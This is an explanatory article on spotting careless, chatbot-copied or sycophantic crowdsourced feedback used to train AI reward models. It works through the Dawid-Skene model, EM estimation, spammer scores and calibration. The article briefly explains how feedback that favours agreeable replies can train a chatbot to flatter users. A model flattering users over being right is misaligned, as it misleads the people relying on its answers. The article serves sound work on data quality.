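# Detecting low-effort or gamed human feedback in crowdsourced labelling for AI training

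## Human feedback for training AI and the ways it goes bad

Developers train AI systems partly on large numbers of human judgements, such as what a photograph shows, whether a comment is abusive, or which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. The people paid to make these judgements are workers, also called annotators, labellers or raters. The company or research group that pays them is the requester. In crowdsourcing, the requester splits a job into many small items and offers them to anyone who qualifies through an online platform, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or Prolific. Many workers judge each item with care, but some click at random, copy a machine's answer, or reward a reply for flattering the user, and their answers enter the training data too. These answers are hard to find because the requester seldom has correct answers to compare them with.

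### Labels, votes and comparisons

In a labelling job, a worker sees an item and instructions, then picks a label from a fixed list. Any one worker can be wrong, so requesters often buy labels from several workers for each item and take the majority vote. If each worker gets a yes-or-no item right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three workers is right 89.6% of the time, and the majority of five 94.2%. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's spread in language research to a 2008 demonstration by Snow and colleagues that pooled judgements from non-experts can match experts' work in quality.

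The gain from taking the majority vote of three workers disappears if one of them clicks at random. The majority is then right 80% of the time, the same as a single careful worker, who would cost a third as much. If two click at random, the majority is right 65% of the time.

Requesters therefore mix in gold questions, which are items whose right answer they already know, and drop workers who miss too many. Gold questions cost money, since someone trustworthy has to answer them first, and workers can learn to recognise the ones that come round again. They also presuppose that the item has a right answer. (Statistical models can estimate a worker's accuracy without any known answers, from the pattern of agreement among workers.)

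For chatbots, the usual item is a preference comparison: the worker reads a prompt and two responses and chooses the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The standard recipe ties scores to choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests. If the two responses have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a worker prefers A is

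P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the workers' recorded choices as closely as possible. The developer then has the chatbot write new responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely. No human looks at most of these scores. A habit that many workers share can pass into the reward model and from there into the chatbot.

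### Why the requester usually cannot check

Requesters pay for labels because they don't already have the answers, so they have no answer key to check the work against. Judging every item a second time costs about as much as the original labelling. For preference comparisons, the second judgment is also only another opinion, since two careful people can disagree about which of two poems is better.

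Companies that buy feedback on a large scale add a second layer of workers to review the first. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes one such arrangement, based on internal documents and interviews with contractors. The projects for OpenAI can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the others' work, partly to catch people who use AI. One document forbids reviewers to run AI-detection tools, which it describes as unreliable, and tells them to judge the overall pattern. Reviewers rely on repetitive wording, machine-like punctuation and very quick completion. These signs are reasonable grounds for suspicion in a written critique, but they are little help when the worker has only clicked on one of two responses.

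Paying per item makes the problem worse. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid MTurk workers $1 for each summary of a medical abstract and estimated that a summary would take about four minutes, which works out to $15 an hour. A worker who finished in one minute would earn $60 an hour. If the requester can't tell a rushed summary from a careful one, both workers receive $1, and the careful one earns less per hour.

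Some feedback work pays by the hour. Nieman Lab profiled a freelance journalist who rates chatbot responses against a rubric on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, mostly for $17 to $20 an hour. Hourly pay gives workers less reason to rush, but it also lets them put in little effort. Futurism noted that Mercor, another supplier of such labour, makes its contractors install time-tracking software. Other data work pays far less. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) put average pay for data microtasks in Brazil at under $2 an hour. Pay that low makes it hard for workers to spend the time needed to read two long responses closely.

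### Five kinds of bad feedback

Complaints about "low-quality" feedback run together several behaviours that have different causes and leave different traces in the data:

- Random clicking. A worker chooses the left or the right response on a whim, having read neither.
- Always giving the commonest answer. Most comments in a batch are harmless, so the worker marks every comment harmless.
- Accepting a suggestion. A suggestion is a machine-produced answer that the worker sees before deciding; the box already contains the word "cat", and the worker presses "confirm" without looking at the picture.
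- Secretly copying a chatbot. The worker pastes both responses into ChatGPT and submits its verdict as their own.
- Favouring the agreeable response. The worker prefers the reply that praises a user's faulty business plan to the one that points out the fault.

The first four are low-effort feedback when the worker answers without judging the item. Random clicking always is. The next three are harder to classify from the record, because careful work can produce identical entries. If 97% of the comments really are harmless, an honest worker will mark almost all of them harmless. A worker who studies a picture of a cat and confirms the label "cat" leaves the same entry as one who never looked. A worker who consults a chatbot, checks its answer and agrees may leave the same entry as one who copied it unchecked.

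Sycophantic feedback is human judgement that rewards a response for agreeing with or flattering the user rather than for being right. Even a diligent worker can read both replies twice and sincerely prefer the flattering one, so this worker would pass a test of effort.

Random and systematic errors in feedback affect a reward model differently, as the Bradley-Terry formula shows. Suppose careful workers comparing a right response with a wrong one prefer the right one 90% of the time. If random clickers supply 30% of the comparisons, the right response wins 78% of the time (0.7 × 90% plus 0.3 × 50%), and the best-fitting score gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.3. The right response still scores higher, and more comparisons from the same crowd would measure the gap more precisely. If instead half the crowd always chooses the agreeable response, and the wrong response is the agreeable one, the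 right response wins 45% of the time and the gap falls to about −0.2. More comparisons from this crowd would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong ranking. Workers who copy the same mistaken chatbot would have the same effect.

### How often workers do it

The first measurements of chatbot copying date from mid-2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release, and are now out of date. Veselovsky and colleagues paid 44 MTurk workers to condense medical abstracts of about 2,000 characters into paragraphs of about 100 words. They picked the task because it is laborious for people and easy for chatbots, so their estimate of chatbot use is probably towards the high end for its time. They trained a classifier to tell machine text from human text, using 128 summaries that people had written for a study published in 2019, the original abstracts, and 320 summaries that ChatGPT had produced from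 the same instructions. The classifier was right on 99% of test examples.

The classifier rated 21 of the 46 distinct summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be synthetic. With a stricter cut-off of 98% probability, that fell to 15 (33%). The often-repeated range of "33–46%" reflects the choice of cut-off. Sampling error makes the uncertainty larger, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two estimates together run from 20% to 61%. Keystroke logs offered a partial check, since five workers had typed their summaries without pasting anything and the classifier labelled all five summaries as human.

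A few weeks later the group ran the same task on Prolific and published the results in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky et al., 2025). They first gave 161 workers no instructions about chatbots and estimated that about a third of the summaries were synthetic (33.3% to 35.4%, depending on the counting method). They then recruited 720 workers to test ways of reducing that share. Some workers got no request, some got a hint to summarise "in your own words", and some were asked directly not to use chatbots. Within each group, workers saw the abstract as ordinary text, as an image, or on a page that blocked copying and pasting.

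The direct request combined with the image cut estimated chatbot use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Blocking copy-paste also reduced it by a statistically significant amount, but the hint did not. Asking workers afterwards didn't help much either, since only 11 of the 31 workers whom the most reliable signs marked as chatbot users admitted it.

The same experiments suggest that poor quality is an unreliable sign of copying. Summaries that the classifier marked as synthetic kept 40.1% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for the human ones. They also resembled one another much more closely. Because copies from one machine tend to agree, a method that treats agreement as a sign of accuracy will tend to rate the copyists highly.

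Newer figures differ widely between recruitment platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) report a survey on drones and privacy, run in July and August 2025 with 250 participants who all had approval rates above 98% on their platform. Using copy-and-paste records and participants' own admissions, they flagged 8% of respondents to the basic version on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. They could not confirm individual cases, and the groups were small (50 and 49 people). Some of the MTurk respondents may not have been separate individuals, since 40.8% came from closely related internet addresses. Even so, misclassification alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap, and a 98% approval rate is evidently a weak guarantee of how a participant will complete a task.

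Xu and Malkin also tried blocking copy-paste on MTurk. At least 27.5% of that group still appeared to have used a chatbot, and 29.4% gave worthless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. The block seems to have pushed some workers from one kind of low-effort feedback into another. Suspected chatbot users did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question, with 67.4% correct against 90.9% for everyone else, although all the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tested answered it correctly. They guess that these people used a chatbot for the written questions and clicked carelessly through the rest.

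Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 reported seeing chatbot use in their data, though this doesn't show what share of workers used chatbots. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported chatbot use more often (60%), which suggests that some of the others had missed it. The warning signs the 44 most often named were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion (28 each). Fast completion seems unreliable as a sign, because Xu and Malkin found that suspected chatbot users were no faster than other respondents. Their median time was longer, at 607 seconds against 372, though the difference was not statistically significant.

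All of these figures concern written answers, where copied text can be examined. No comparable measurement exists for preference comparisons, and the evidence comes from leaked documents and workers' accounts. In 2025 Sam Blum reported in *Inc* on Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024; Techmeme's *Internal docs* summarised his finding as a flood of "spammy behavior" from unqualified contractors. Landymore relayed the details in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Scale's documents described the spam as gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes", in a programme that was supposed to employ subject experts. A former manager recalled that the company once assigned 800 spammers to a single team. Former contractors said that many spammers were paid, and that some who lost their accounts returned using disguised internet addresses.

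Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. Scale did not deny in its reply that it had received spam. How much of that spam reached Google remains in dispute, and no published figure settles the question.

Later reports deal more directly with the rating of chatbot responses. Futurism reported that a Mercor spokeswoman had told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs. Two of the contractors who spoke to Cox in September 2026 said that people on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI, and one shared what they said was their own termination letter. We can't tell from a handful of anonymous accounts how common this is. Another worker, who had helped train models for various AI companies, told Cox that they had chosen responses at random or deliberately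 picked the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. The others may well outvote this worker if several people judge each pair, but if the developer buys only one judgement per pair, the worker's random or deliberately bad choices go straight into the training data.

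## How the Dawid-Skene model estimates accuracy without known answers

When several doctors question the same patient, their notes often disagree, and nobody can look up the true answer. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates from the notes alone in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. A requester with overlapping labels and no answer key has the same problem. Wortman Vaughan's (2018) survey of crowdsourcing for machine learning, *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, traces much of the research on combining labels back to the 1979 model.

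The method works because careful workers tend to agree, since they are all judging the same item and it has one right answer. A worker who clicks at random matches other workers only by chance. If the right answer is the only reason workers agree more often than chance, the amount of extra agreement shows how often each of them is right.

### One error-rate table per worker

The Dawid-Skene model is a description of how the recorded labels came about. Each item belongs to one of *K* classes, such as "abusive" and "harmless", and the requester doesn't see which. A share πₖ of all items belongs to class *k*. Each worker *j* has an error-rate table θⱼ, whose entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that this worker answers *l* when the truth is *k*. A worker who screens comments might have this table:

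| True class | Answers "abusive" | Answers "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 70% | 30% |
| Harmless | 5% | 95% |

This worker misses nearly a third of the abuse but rarely flags an innocent comment, and a single accuracy figure would not show this difference. The tables grow quickly, however, since each worker's table has *K*² entries for *K* classes (Lefort, Charlier and colleagues, *Peerannot*, 2024). Ten classes require 100 entries per worker, of which 90 are free to vary because each row must add up to 100%. A simpler version, the "one-coin" model, gives each worker one accuracy for all classes.

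Dawid and Skene also assumed that workers' errors are conditionally independent, meaning that once an item's true class is known, one worker's errors don't help predict another's. If two workers each mislabel 10% of harmless comments, both should mislabel the same harmless comment about 1% of the time. The assumption fails if some comments are harder to label than others of the same class, or if both workers see the same machine suggestion.

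Write yᵢⱼ for worker *j*'s answer on item *i*. The probability of the whole set of recorded labels, which statisticians call the likelihood, is then

L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

If item *i* belongs to class *k*, conditional independence allows us to multiply the probabilities of the workers' separate answers, which gives the last product in the formula. The true class is unknown, so the formula weights the product for each possible class by that class's frequency and adds the results. It then multiplies these sums across items. If a worker skipped an item, their factor for that item drops out. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the manual for the statistical software Stan, gives the same expression and matches it to an equation in the 1979 paper.

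For instance, suppose the true answer is yes for half of a set of yes/no items, and three workers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. On one item, the first worker answers yes and the other two answer no. If the truth is yes, this pattern has probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. If the truth is no, it has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. Weighting each by one half gives 0.055, so the pattern should appear on 5.5% of items. Fitting the model means looking for the class frequencies and error rates that make the recorded patterns most probable.

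### Why agreement reveals accuracy

For yes/no items, a few lines of algebra can replace the search. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) gives the algebra for cases where "yes" and "no" are equally common as true answers and each worker is equally accurate on both.

Code yes as +1 and no as −1, and define each worker's reliability as

b = 2 × accuracy − 1

A perfect worker has *b* = 1, one who flips a coin has *b* = 0, and one who is always wrong has *b* = −1. Multiplying two workers' answers to the same item gives +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, so the average product over many items, C₁₂, is twice their agreement rate minus one. The requester can calculate C₁₂ without an answer key.

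To connect it to accuracy, multiply each worker's answer by the true answer. The result is +1 when the worker is right and −1 when the worker is wrong, and its average is exactly *b*. The true answer multiplied by itself is always 1, so it cancels when we multiply the two workers' results together. Conditional independence then lets us replace the average of the product with the product of the averages:

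C₁₂ = b₁ × b₂

A third worker supplies two more equations, C₁₃ = b₁ × b₃ and C₂₃ = b₂ × b₃. Multiplying the first two of the three equations and dividing by the last removes b₂ and b₃:

b₁² = C₁₂ × C₁₃ / C₂₃

Suppose workers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, workers 1 and 3 on 66%, and workers 2 and 3 on 62%. The three averages are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so b₁ is 0.8 and worker 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives b₂ = 0.6 and b₃ = 0.4, so worker 2 is right 80% of the time and worker 3 70%.

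A cruder method is to rank workers by their average agreement with the others. Here the averages are 70%, 68% and 64%, which puts the workers in the right order but makes them look almost equally accurate. The best worker's average falls whenever a colleague is wrong, and the formula corrects for this.

The shortcut depends on each worker being equally accurate on both classes. Two workers who answer no to everything agree 100% of the time, so the formula would treat them as perfectly reliable. The full error-rate tables avoid this mistake because a worker whose answer doesn't depend on the item has two identical rows. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) show in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that such a worker's answers don't change the class probabilities.

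### The algorithm, step by step

With the full tables there is no equally short formula, and the requester faces a circular problem. Anyone who had the right answers could count each worker's errors. Anyone who had the error rates could work out the most likely answers. Dawid and Skene broke the circle with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure that alternates between the two calculations. In outline:

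1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Treat those answers as correct, and count how often each class occurs and how often each worker gives each answer to it.
3. Use these frequencies and error rates to calculate, for every item, the probability of each class.
4. Recount the class frequencies and error-rate tables with these probabilities as weights, so that an item with a 70% chance of being a yes counts as 0.7 of a yes and 0.3 of a no.
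5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, write out both updates for a version in which all classes are equally common. With class frequencies included, the probability of class *k* for item *i* in step 3 is

qᵢ(k) = πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ), divided by the same expression summed over all classes

In step 4, the new θⱼ(k, l) is the sum of qᵢ(k) over the items that worker *j* labelled *l*, divided by the sum of qᵢ(k) over all the items that worker *j* labelled.

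Step 3 can be checked by hand for the three workers above. When the 90% worker says yes and the other two say no, yes has a weight of 0.054 and no has a weight of 0.056. The probability of yes is 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.056), or about 49%, so the majority's answer is slightly more likely. If the first worker were right 91% of the time, the probability of yes would be 52%, and that worker's answer would be more likely despite the other two disagreeing.

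Step 3 is a weighted vote. For yes/no items with balanced classes, each worker's vote has a weight of ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), and Bonald and Combes prove that no other rule makes fewer errors when the accuracies are known. The 90% worker has a weight of 2.20. The other two have weights of 1.39 and 0.85, which total 2.23 before rounding, so they narrowly outvote the 90% worker when they agree with each other. A worker who guesses at random has a weight of zero. A worker who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their yes counts as evidence for no.

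When some classes are more common than others, their frequencies also affect the result. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which two workers choose class 1 for an item and a third chooses class 2. Only 20% of items belong to class 1. The two workers in the majority wrongly choose class 1 for 40% and 30% of class 2 items, while the dissenter wrongly chooses class 2 for only 10% of class 1 items. Multiplying each class's frequency by the probabilities of the three workers' answers gives class 1 a weight of 0.00975 and class 2 a weight of 0.0768, so the majority's answer has an 11% probability of being correct.

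The table below tracks the algorithm's estimates for the three workers, assuming balanced classes, a single accuracy for each worker, and enough items that chance doesn't affect them.

| Stage | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting against the majority vote | 89.0% | 85.0% | 77.0% |
| After one round | 87.8% | 82.4% | 72.4% |
| After four rounds | 88.4% | 81.2% | 70.4% |
| True accuracy | 90.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |

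The first row overstates worker 3's accuracy, because their own vote helps to create the majority that serves as the answer key. Later rounds gradually undo this, in a procedure that Dawid and Skene described as "slow but sure". When worker 1 disagrees with the other two, the majority vote puts the chance that worker 1 is right at zero. That estimate rises to 30% after the first round and 41% after the fourth, and eventually reaches 49%.

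### What the estimates need

Two workers are not enough to determine their accuracies, because an average product of 0.48 fits 90% and 80%, 98% and 75%, or about 85% for both. Two workers are also too few to estimate the full tables. With yes/no items, they can produce four patterns of answers, whose frequencies add up to 100%, so the data provide three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: one class frequency and two error rates for each worker. With three workers, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. Bonald and Combes show that in their setting every reliability can be recovered if at least three workers do better or worse than chance and the average reliability is positive.

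The second condition is needed because the same labels also fit a mirror-image solution, in which every inferred answer is reversed and the three workers are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Each *b* changes sign, but the product of any two stays the same, so the three pairs of workers still agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items. The likelihood is also identical, so collecting more labels of the same kind can't reveal which solution is true. With more than two classes, any renaming of the classes fits equally well, so five classes have 120 equivalent solutions.

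The requester has to choose between the copies on other grounds. Starting from the majority vote implicitly assumes that the crowd is usually right. The model in Stan's manual makes this assumption explicit with a prior (a starting belief expressed in probabilities) that favours workers who do better than chance. A few gold questions would also help. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones if too many workers give deliberately wrong answers, although they saw no sign of this in their own datasets.

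The choice of which workers to believe is fragile when workers are, on average, only slightly more accurate than chance. Bonald and Combes simulated 50 workers and 10,000 yes/no items, with each worker answering about a quarter of them. Two workers were right 95% of the time and two were wrong 95% of the time. The other 46 were right about 51% of the time, so their answers gave very little evidence about which pair to believe. Majority voting mislabelled 47% of the items. Ten rounds of EM, from a starting point that Zhang and colleagues designed, mislabelled 40%. Bonald and Combes's method, which applies the three-worker formula to the most informative pair of colleagues and then works out the signs separately, mislabelled 19%. A weighted vote using the true accuracies mislabelled 18%, so the answers contained information that EM failed to use. When the 46 workers' accuracy rose to about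 58%, EM's error rate fell to 12.7%, close to the best possible rate of 12.6%.

The estimates also need many labels. If the three workers from the earlier example share only 100 items, their agreement rates will be off by about five percentage points from chance alone. If workers 2 and 3 agree on 57 items instead of the expected 62, and the other two rates are exactly right, the formula gives worker 1 an accuracy of 102%. If they agree on 67, it gives 84%.

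Bonald and Combes worked out how the required number of items grows. To estimate the size of every worker's *b* to within an error ε, their method needs a number of items proportional to

1 / (α² × a⁴ × ε²)

apart from a logarithmic factor, and they prove that no method can do much better on the hardest cases. Here α is the share of items that each worker answers, and *a* measures how reliable the best available pair of colleagues is. The square on α comes from overlap, since two workers who each answer 10% of the items will share only 1% of them. Halving α therefore quadruples the number of items, and halving *a* multiplies it by sixteen. Working out the signs has a separate cost, which rises as the average reliability approaches zero.

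Crowdsourced labels are often very sparse. One dataset that Bonald and Combes used, on the relevance of web search results, has 177 workers and 2,653 items, and each worker labelled about 3% of the items on average. If items had been assigned at random, a typical pair of workers would have two or three in common. The method can still work because it pools evidence from many pairs, but the accuracy of a worker who labelled only a handful of items remains practically unknown. Bonald and Combes removed everyone with fewer than ten labels. Without that step, none of the algorithms they tried could consistently match a simple majority vote.

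Workers who have labelled only a few items can also distort the results. If someone has labelled three items, all apparently correctly, their estimated error rate is zero and their vote has infinite weight. Their next answer would settle an item however many people disagreed. The usual remedy is to add imaginary labels to each worker's record. Stan's manual suggests a prior that, for yes/no items, amounts to five imaginary correct answers and one wrong one in each class. A worker with three correct answers out of three in a class would have an estimated accuracy of 8/9, or 89%, for that class. The imaginary labels have less effect as the worker labels more items.

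### Starting points and guarantees

Even with ample data, EM can also miss the best solution. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the likelihood can have several peaks, and the algorithm climbs the one nearest its starting point. That peak may be only a local optimum, lower than the highest one, with no outward sign of this. A common precaution is to run EM from several random starts and keep the best result, but this doesn't guarantee finding the highest peak.

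For decades, the method performed well with little theory to explain why. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, proved how quickly a modified version of the algorithm converges. Zhang and colleagues then looked for a starting point from which ordinary EM would reach the right maximum of the likelihood.

Their method extends the three-worker formula to full error-rate tables. They split the workers into three groups and average the answers within each, so that the groups take the place of workers 1, 2 and 3. They then measure how often each combination of answers occurs across two groups and across all three. A spectral method breaks these tables of combinations into simpler components, much as one finds the eigenvectors of a matrix. This recovers each group's average error-rate table and the frequency of each class.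 The components have no particular order, so the method matches each one to the class that the group most often names. They then estimate a table for each worker by comparing that worker's answers with those of another group, and use these individual tables as the starting point for EM.

When each worker has a single accuracy, the procedure is nearly the same as the formula above. For each worker, it picks the two colleagues whose agreement with each other is furthest from chance and takes the square root of the same ratio. It then flips all the estimates if their average is below chance.

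Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, even one round of EM from this start identifies every item's class correctly and estimates the tables about as accurately as any method could. The proof takes the Dawid-Skene model as true, conditional independence included, and makes several further demands:

- Every class must occur, and every worker must label some share of the items.
- Within each of the three groups, the right answer must on average be more likely than any particular wrong one. Individual workers may be worse than this.
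- The groups' average tables must differ enough from class to class that the calculation can tell the classes apart.
- Every entry in every worker's table must be above zero. Where this fails, Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing a small share of the answers with random ones.
- There must be enough workers and enough items.

The number of items the theorem requires grows with the fifth power of the number of classes. It also grows with the inverse thirteenth power of a quantity that measures how clearly the groups' answers separate the classes, so halving that quantity multiplies the requirement by 8,192. That many items is enough for the guarantee, but the method may need far fewer in practice. A one-coin version has a much milder requirement, which depends mainly on the third most informative worker and the crowd's average accuracy. Getting every item right also takes more informative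 answers per item as the dataset grows. A developer who buys only one judgement per item gets no such guarantee, because the workers' answers don't overlap and there is no agreement to analyse.

On real data the special start has made little difference. Zhang and colleagues compared error rates on five datasets whose right answers they could look up:

| Dataset | Classes | Items | Workers | Majority vote | EM from majority vote | EM from spectral start |
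|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 2 | 108 | 39 | 24.1% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 2 | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Document quality (TREC) | 2 | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% | 29.8% |
| Dog breeds | 4 | 807 | 52 | 19.6% | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| Web search relevance | 5 | 2,665 | 177 | 26.9% | 15.7% | 15.9% |

Both versions beat majority voting every time, and neither start consistently beats the other. The majority vote seems a good enough start when the crowd is mostly competent. The simulation with two honest and two contrary experts shows that the spectral start can also fail.

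Bonald and Combes got less encouraging results from some of the same data. On the RTE items, EM from the spectral start had an error rate of 16% after ten rounds, compared with 10% for majority voting and 38% for their own method. They saw clear gains over majority voting on only two of their six datasets, birds and web search. The two teams prepared the data differently, and Zhang and colleagues ran EM until it converged, while Bonald and Combes stopped it after ten rounds. Neither paper shows which difference explains the gap, but the gap is a warning that implementation details can decide whether the method helps or hurts. Wortman Vaughan describes a more reassuring comparison of seventeen algorithms, in which different algorithms did best on different datasets but the original Dawid-Skene method was fairly robust.

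### Whether the probabilities are calibrated

The algorithm gives each item an answer and a probability that the answer is right. A requester might use these probabilities to decide which items need another opinion. This only works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 90% are right about 90% of the time.

*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) proves that the exact probability of each class, given all the workers' answers, is perfectly calibrated if the data follow the model. This is almost true by definition. In practice, the requester has to estimate the workers' error rates, and real workers may not behave as the model assumes.

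Singer and colleagues tested the methods on 39 datasets of human labels, covering images and language tasks such as sentiment and toxic comments. To measure calibration, they sorted the items into bins by the confidence each method assigned, measured the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more items. The average calibration error was 13.58 percentage points for the Dawid-Skene model and 11.98 for majority voting, which used the share of votes as its confidence.

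Majority voting is underconfident, while the Dawid-Skene model is overconfident. If ten workers who are each right 70% of the time split seven to three, the majority's share of the vote is 70%, but the majority would be right on about 97% of such items if the workers' errors were independent. Singer and colleagues don't isolate the cause of the Dawid-Skene model's overconfidence, but likely contributors include treating estimated error rates as exact and mistakes that workers share. When five workers with 80% accuracy all agree, the model gives a 99.9% probability that they are right. If all five were reacting to the same misleading detail, their agreement would be little more evidence than one worker's answer.

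Overconfident probabilities also distort the assessment of workers, because the algorithm uses the same probabilities to calculate their error-rate tables. If it is too confident in an item's label, it counts almost a full error against anyone who chose a different one, including a careful worker who was right.

More data seems to help if a dataset has both many items and many labels per item. On the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and an average of at least ten labels per item, the Dawid-Skene error averaged 5.44 points. It averaged 12.13 points across all large datasets and 11.58 across all heavily labelled ones. Six datasets are too few to estimate the effect precisely.

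A correction called temperature scaling removes much of the overconfidence. It raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With *T* = 2, a stated 99% becomes 91% and a stated 90% becomes 75%. The classes keep their order, so the chosen answer never changes. Singer and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the Dawid-Skene error from 13.58 to 5.88 points across the 39 datasets. However, they needed items with known answers to choose *T*, so a requester who wants trustworthy probabilities has to pay for some gold questions.

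## Telling a spammer from a biased or struggling worker

After fitting the Dawid-Skene model, a requester has an error-rate table for each worker and must decide how to treat that worker. Ranking workers by overall accuracy doesn't settle this, because workers who need different treatment may label the same share of items correctly. Someone who clicks without reading adds nothing and should be removed. Someone who reads every item but applies too strict a standard can stay, because the requester can correct for the strictness. Someone who tries hard and still struggles may need clearer instructions or easier items.

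### Answers that don't depend on the truth

*Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) defines a spammer as a worker whose answers don't depend on the true answer, so all the rows of the worker's error-rate table are identical. The definition covers a worker who flips a coin and one who gives the same answer every time, whatever their motives.

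For yes/no items, Raykar and Yu turn the definition into a score:

score = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Suppose workers mark chatbot replies as "safe" or "unsafe". Sensitivity is the share of unsafe replies that a worker marks "unsafe", and specificity is the share of safe replies that the worker marks "safe". Their sum minus one is the difference between two rates: how often the worker answers "unsafe" when the reply is unsafe, and how often when it is safe. If the rates are equal, the answer carries no information and the score is 0. A perfect worker scores 1. If 90% of the replies are safe, four workers might compare like this:

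| Worker | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "safe" | 0% | 100% | 90% | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time on both classes | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.36 |
| Strict: catches everything unsafe, but flags 30% of safe replies | 100% | 70% | 73% | 0.49 |
| Right 10% of the time on both classes | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.64 |

The worker who never looks at the items has the lowest score despite having the highest accuracy. The worker with 10% accuracy has the highest score, because reversing all their answers would make them right 90% of the time. They may have mixed up the two buttons. But squaring removes the sign that shows whether a worker tends to be right or wrong, so a deliberate saboteur with 10% accuracy scores as well as an honest worker with 90%. A requester who pays by this score should check the sign before squaring.

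*CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) instead averages the diagonal entries of the Dawid-Skene table, which gives the four workers 50%, 80%, 85% and 10%. This also exposes the worker who always answers "safe", because guessing would also score 50%, but it ranks the reversed worker last.

Both summaries are noisy when one class is rare. Suppose a worker labels 100 replies by flipping a coin, and only 10 of the replies are unsafe. Even if the requester knew every true answer, this worker's measured score would exceed 0.1 about one time in twenty by luck.

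*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) uses data from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players classify phrases in a text, for instance as introducing something new or referring back to something already mentioned. Seven players had admitted to spamming. One of them answered "new" for 92% to 100% of the phrases in each of the four true classes, so the four rows of that player's table were nearly identical. A good player's table had 72% to 96% on the diagonal.

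To extend the score to more classes, we take half the squared distance between each pair of rows and average the results. On the tables Paun and colleagues print, the spammer then scores 0.002 and the good player 0.66. Accuracy separates spammers from good players less cleanly. The spammers' accuracies ranged from about 42% to 74%, and those of 19 established good players from 59% to 94%. A spammer can do fairly well by always choosing "New" because it is the most common class.

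### Correcting bias before judging quality

Some workers make many mistakes that a requester can undo. For example, a worker using a four-level scale of harm (none, mild, serious, extreme) might rate every item one level too high, except extreme items, which can go no higher. This worker labels only the extreme items correctly, but the requester can still infer that "mild" always means none and "serious" always means mild. Only the "extreme" label is ambiguous, because it covers both serious and extreme items.

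*Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang, 2010) therefore corrects predictable bias before judging a worker. It uses the error-rate table and the class frequencies to convert each answer into a probability for each possible true class, then measures how much uncertainty remains. A worker whose corrected answers point clearly to one class is valuable, even if the original answers looked odd. A spammer's corrected answers only repeat the class frequencies.

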